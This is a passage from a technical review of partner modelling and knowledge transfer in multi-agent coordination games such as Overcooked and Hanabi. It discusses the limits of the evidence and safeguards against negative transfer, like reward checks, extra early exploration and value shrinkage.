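*JaxAHT* proposes that partner modelling helps in Overcooked because of the game's role structure, but this is still a conjecture. In Forced Coordination, where the layout divides the work, TALENTS did worse than the general policy with all three training populations. The TALENTS paper suggests that too many of the training partners were ineffective, which left the agent with little reward to learn from. Another possible explanation is that identifying a partner helps little when the layout already determines who does what. Partner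 modelling may be more useful when the partner chooses between roles.

Almost all the evidence comes from partners whose policies stay fixed. This includes the Hanabi study and the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which tests agents with artificial stand-ins for human Hanabi players. Researchers have also tested sudden switches between fixed partners. In Coordination Ring, CooT needed one to six episodes to recover after switches between three partners with different preferences. It is still unknown whether transfer helps with a partner who keeps learning, because the studies with people don't separate the agent's adaptation from the person's.

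### Safeguards

An agent can keep its old library entries when it adds a transferred one. This worked in the pursuit domain with the TwoStageTransfer model. OTLPP could likewise return to the original policy whenever the retrained copy scores lower, though it would need many games to detect a small difference.

The TALENTS paper claims stronger protection: with a truly new partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest partner type from training. But the theorem behind this claim limits errors in predicting the partner's actions, which is different from limiting lost reward, as the example of the kitchen with two counters showed.

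The agent should therefore also check transferred knowledge against the rewards it earns with the new partner. Suppose that in the one-step game, A earned a reward of 1 in 90% of steps with the old partner. With a similar partner, the chance that A would earn nothing in the first three steps is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If this happens and the agent resets both values to 0, it will try B after about five steps on average, instead of 40. Comparing only how the situation changes from step to step would miss the difference between the two tasks in Taylor and Stone's corridor, where the same moves lead to the same places and only the rewards differ.

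Exploring more at the start also helps. If the transferred learner acts randomly half the time during its first ten steps, it has a 94% chance of trying B at least once. It then takes roughly 20 steps to switch to B for good, instead of 45. If A still works, the learner scores a little over 2 points less because of the extra exploration. The agent could also shrink its stored values, so that it still tries A first but B can overtake A more easily. If A's starting value is 0.2, one success with B is enough for B to overtake A after 7 failures of A, instead of 22.

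More exploration does not always help with real partners. PACE, which explores to identify its partner, did worse than the general policy in all five of *CooT*'s kitchens, although *CooT* had adapted it to its own set-up. Exploration can also be harmful if a partner reacts badly to mistakes, as with the Bob who never forgives a wrong move. It is safer to learn from watching such partners before trying anything unusual.
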